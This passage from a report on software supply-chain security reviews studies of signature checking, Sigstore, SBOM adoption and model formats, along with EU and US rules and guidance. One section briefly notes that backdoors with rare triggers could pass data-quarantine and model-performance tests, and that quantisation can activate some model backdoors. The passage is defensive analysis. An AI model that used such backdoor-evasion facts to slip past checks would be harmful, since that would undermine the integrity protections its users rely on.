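Some of the neglect of signature checking is reasonable. Several interviewees pointed out that the person who signs an open-source package is usually a stranger, so a valid signature gives little reason to trust the package. Most relied on code review, scanning or internal copies of packages instead. But those methods would not reliably catch a file that somebody swaps between the build and deployment. Only two of the 18 interviewees checked signatures at that stage, although it is easy to do because the team already knows whose signature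 to expect.

### When signing becomes easier

Sigstore's keyless method removes most of the work of managing keys. Kalu, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 practitioners about it for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*. The two studies appear to draw on the same interviews, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

Eight of the 17 interviewees praised Sigstore for being easy to use, and six worked for teams that had signed nothing before adopting it. Six had trouble with its log, either because a public log could reveal information about their company's software or because they worked on isolated networks. Four ran into limits on how many signatures the public service would make. Organisations can avoid these limits by running a private copy, but only two interviewees had set one up. A five-month attempt to survey other Sigstore users received only seven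 usable replies.

Better evidence comes from problems users reported at the time. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 3,900 discussions on the GitHub pages of Sigstore and four similar systems between November 2021 and November 2025. Complaints about command-line tools, policy settings and verification were especially common. The accounting team's customers would encounter the last two when specifying which repository and workflow to expect.

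Complaints declined for several projects and increased for one, OpenPubKey. A decline could mean that developers fixed the problems or that fewer people used the software. The discussions also leave out people who never tried to verify a signature, a group that includes most of the interviewees.

Practitioners report similar difficulties with provenance. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a day of discussion in September 2025 between researchers and ten practitioners from eight companies. Many of the practitioners were still unsure what SLSA's levels required of them. They also struggled with the volume of provenance records, and with verifying artefacts that stay in storage for years while signing keys change. Several worked at organisations where some teams cared more about releasing code quickly than about fully understanding it.

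### What leading companies do first

For *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption*, Williams and Migues (2025) interviewed 61 practitioners at nine companies with established security groups. They scored each company on 73 tasks, from 0 (not started) to 1 (finished), with 0.25 for a first trial. The table shows some of the average scores.

| Task | Average score |
|---|---|
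| Authenticating users | 1.00 |
| Automated security scanning | 0.97 |
| Short-lived credentials | 0.22 |
| Supplying an SBOM | 0.19 |
| Supplying provenance | 0.08 |
| Using suppliers' SBOMs | 0.03 |

With nine companies, a single trial gives an average of 0.25 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.03, so the last row means that one company was trying out the use of SBOMs and the other eight had not started. *SBOM Challenges for Developers* cites a 2022 Linux Foundation survey in which 76% of 412 organisations were working on SBOM adoption. Both figures can be right, because an organisation can work on producing SBOMs without reading any.

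The companies had mostly finished the tasks they began before supply-chain attacks became a major concern, but newer controls often conflicted with the pressure to release features. Williams and Migues found that developers could generally add any package they wanted, even at companies with an approval process, because they felt they could not wait for approval. Some companies first scanned a new package during the production build, which may be too late to stop malware that runs on installation.

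These interviews took place in 2022 and 2023, when PyPI's trusted publishing was new or not yet available, so the score for short-lived credentials is probably out of date. The scores are also based on what employees said, and confidentiality agreements prevent other researchers from checking the interview records.

Self-reports cannot show how common a practice is among all developers or whether it has ever stopped an attack. The people in these studies were mostly specialists who had agreed to talk about security, and they may have exaggerated how careful they were. The high figures for signing are therefore doubtful, but the finding that these specialists rarely check signatures is more credible because they admitted it themselves. Ordinary developers probably check even fewer.

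### People who work with models

There is less evidence about machine-learning engineers. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that a participant in a 2024 industry meeting said nobody had solved the problem of confirming that a downloaded model came from its claimed author. Model signing has since solved part of this problem.

Engineers may also decline a safer option even when somebody else has done most of the work. A Hugging Face tool converts a publisher's pickle files to safetensors and proposes the change. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that developers were not accepting these proposals. One possible reason is that a publisher who keeps both formats has to update both, or users will get different results depending on which file they load. Deleting the pickle file avoids this problem and removes the security risk, but can break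 older programs that expect the file.

Practitioners say they want better records. The developers of one AIBOM format interviewed people who had not helped design it, without first showing them its fields. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) reports that one interviewee asked for details of licensing, provenance and testing, all of which the format covers. Such interviews can show that a format has sensible fields, but experience with SBOMs suggests that many organisations would file the resulting AIBOMs without reading them.

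### Advice from governments

The joint guidance from eight countries' agencies began as an Australian publication in October 2025. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US helped expand it in March 2026. It covers five components: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and outside services. It is advisory, and organisations choose measures based on their own risk assessments.

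The agencies recommend checking digests or signatures for data, models and software, but warn that these checks cannot detect changes made before publication. They also recommend using model formats that cannot run code and keeping an internal list of model versions that the organisation has tested and approved. They advise giving software only the permissions it needs, and including limits on data use and a right to audit in suppliers' contracts. They also say organisations should "require and maintain" an AIBOM and an SBOM, or equivalent documents.

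A summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists four new sections on assessing the supply chain, revising risk management, quarantining outside data until it passes tests, and testing models' performance. The last two could help catch poisoned data, although a backdoor with a rare trigger would probably pass both. The summary lists no change to the sections on verifying data and models.

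The agencies suggest that users could rebuild a model from its components and compare checksums, but this rarely works because training seldom produces exactly the same model twice. They also suggest compressing or fine-tuning a model to disrupt hidden malware. That may work, but quantisation, a common form of compression, can also activate some backdoors.

The US standards agency NIST gives more specific advice in its voluntary 2024 secure-development profile for generative AI. It recommends that developers protect training data and weights from unauthorised changes, publish digests or signatures for their models, and record the provenance of each model and its components. Before using someone else's model, dataset or adapter, they should verify its integrity and scan it for malicious content. They should also examine training data for signs of poisoning.

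### What EU law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding on companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU. If the accounting team's customers there install its container on their own servers, the container is probably covered. The Act became law in December 2024 and takes effect in stages. Manufacturers have had to report certain incidents since 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. From then on, a manufacturer must:

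- take due care that outside components, including open-source ones, do not make the product insecure
- prepare an SBOM that covers at least the *top-level dependencies*, meaning the components that the manufacturer chose directly
- tell a component's maintainer about any vulnerability it finds there
- protect the product's programs and settings from unauthorised changes
- distribute updates securely

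The Act's SBOM duty is narrower than CISA's recommendation. Under the Act, the team could list the dozen Python packages it chose and leave out everything those packages install. Manufacturers must give the SBOM to the authorities on request, but the Act does not require them to give it to customers.

The duty of care is also loose. The Act's introductory text suggests checking that a component receives regular updates and has no known vulnerabilities, but does not mention checking its signature. LiteLLM would have passed both suggested checks just before each of its compromises.

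The reporting duty fits supply-chain attacks better. It covers severe incidents that have put, or could put, malicious code into a product, which would include a hijacked release like LiteLLM's in October. The manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Breaking the Act's main duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

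A separate law, the EU's AI Act, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The code of practice for such models, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Developers who sign it agree to keep a register of every place where unreleased weights are stored, encrypt the weights, and give access only to the people and programs that need it. They also agree to review that access at least every six months and to check the training data for signs of tampering. Signing is voluntary, and developers may use other measures that achieve the same aims, but the legal duty applies either way. The accounting team's fine-tuned model is far too small for these rules to apply.

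### What US rules require

US requirements have changed several times, as *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) describes in its account of a July 2025 meeting with 12 people from six US government agencies. A 2021 executive order led to a form on which suppliers' executives declared that their companies followed secure development practices. A January 2025 order would have replaced these general declarations with technical evidence that software could check, but a later order withdrew that plan. In January 2026 the White House budget office cancelled the government-wide requirement for the form. Individual agencies can still ask for the form or an SBOM.

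Hamer and colleagues say that the 2021 order obliged every supplier to provide a complete SBOM. The officials at their meeting called the wording voluntary, which is closer to how the government applied the order. Some suppliers told the officials that producing an SBOM was impossible, sent only part of one, or said that they used open-source software without naming it. One official's solution was to ask for the source code and generate the SBOM independently.

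Some narrower rules are binding. Makers of internet-connected medical devices must give the US Food and Drug Administration a software bill of materials when they apply to sell a new device. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or theft, and to follow what they publish.

### Requirements that paperwork can meet

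The table compares these requirements by how easily a company could meet them without improving its security.

| Requirement | Status | What could satisfy it on paper |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM under the Cyber Resilience Act | Law from December 2027 | A list from any generator, unless an authority compares it with the product |
| Incident reports under the same Act | Law since September 2026 | Little, because outsiders often discover the attack too |
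| Access reviews under the EU code | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty | A review that approves everyone |
| Secure-development form for US agencies | Each agency's choice | An executive's signature |
| California's rule on weights | Law since January 2026 | A vague policy that is easy to follow |
| Checks before using a model (NIST and the eight countries) | Advice | Nothing is required |

*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) examined 55,444 software bills of materials (SBOMs) that six tools generated from 3,287 code repositories. Agreement between the tools about which packages a project contained was as low as 7.84% to 12.77%. A manufacturer could therefore supply a seriously incomplete SBOM in good faith. An interview study described in *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025) proposed a public agency to audit SBOMs,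 but neither the Cyber Resilience Act nor the US rules create one.

The requirements also address practitioners' complaints poorly. None of them makes keys easier to manage or explains SLSA's levels. NIST and the eight countries advise checking signatures but don't require it. The Cyber Resilience Act will make European manufacturers produce SBOMs, but a customer whose supplier refuses to share one will be in much the same position as the American officials. The Act's fines do address the pressure to release quickly, because they give managers a financial reason to accept some delay.

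Defenders of the requirements can reply that paperwork has to come before verification. The officials recalled that no SBOM tools existed in 2021, but by 2025 some could almost produce good results. In the 2024 signing study, nine interviewees said their organisations had adopted measures such as SBOMs because of regulations or standards. An unread SBOM also becomes useful when somebody announces a vulnerable package, and a company that never made one may struggle to reconstruct it for an old release. One official hoped that SBOMs would embarrass suppliers into replacing outdated components.

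A signed declaration can also change behaviour without an inspection. One interviewee in the signing study said a senior executive had to vouch for the company's releases and could be sued personally if the statement was wrong. The executive therefore had a strong reason to ask the engineers for evidence.

This reply is convincing for records that help after an attack, such as SBOMs, and for claims that a court could later test. It is weaker for signatures and provenance, which prevent an attack only if somebody checks them before the software runs. Interviewees in the same study said regulations had no direct effect on their use of signing. Requiring registries or deployment systems to reject unverified files would address this more directly, because customers would not have to remember to check.
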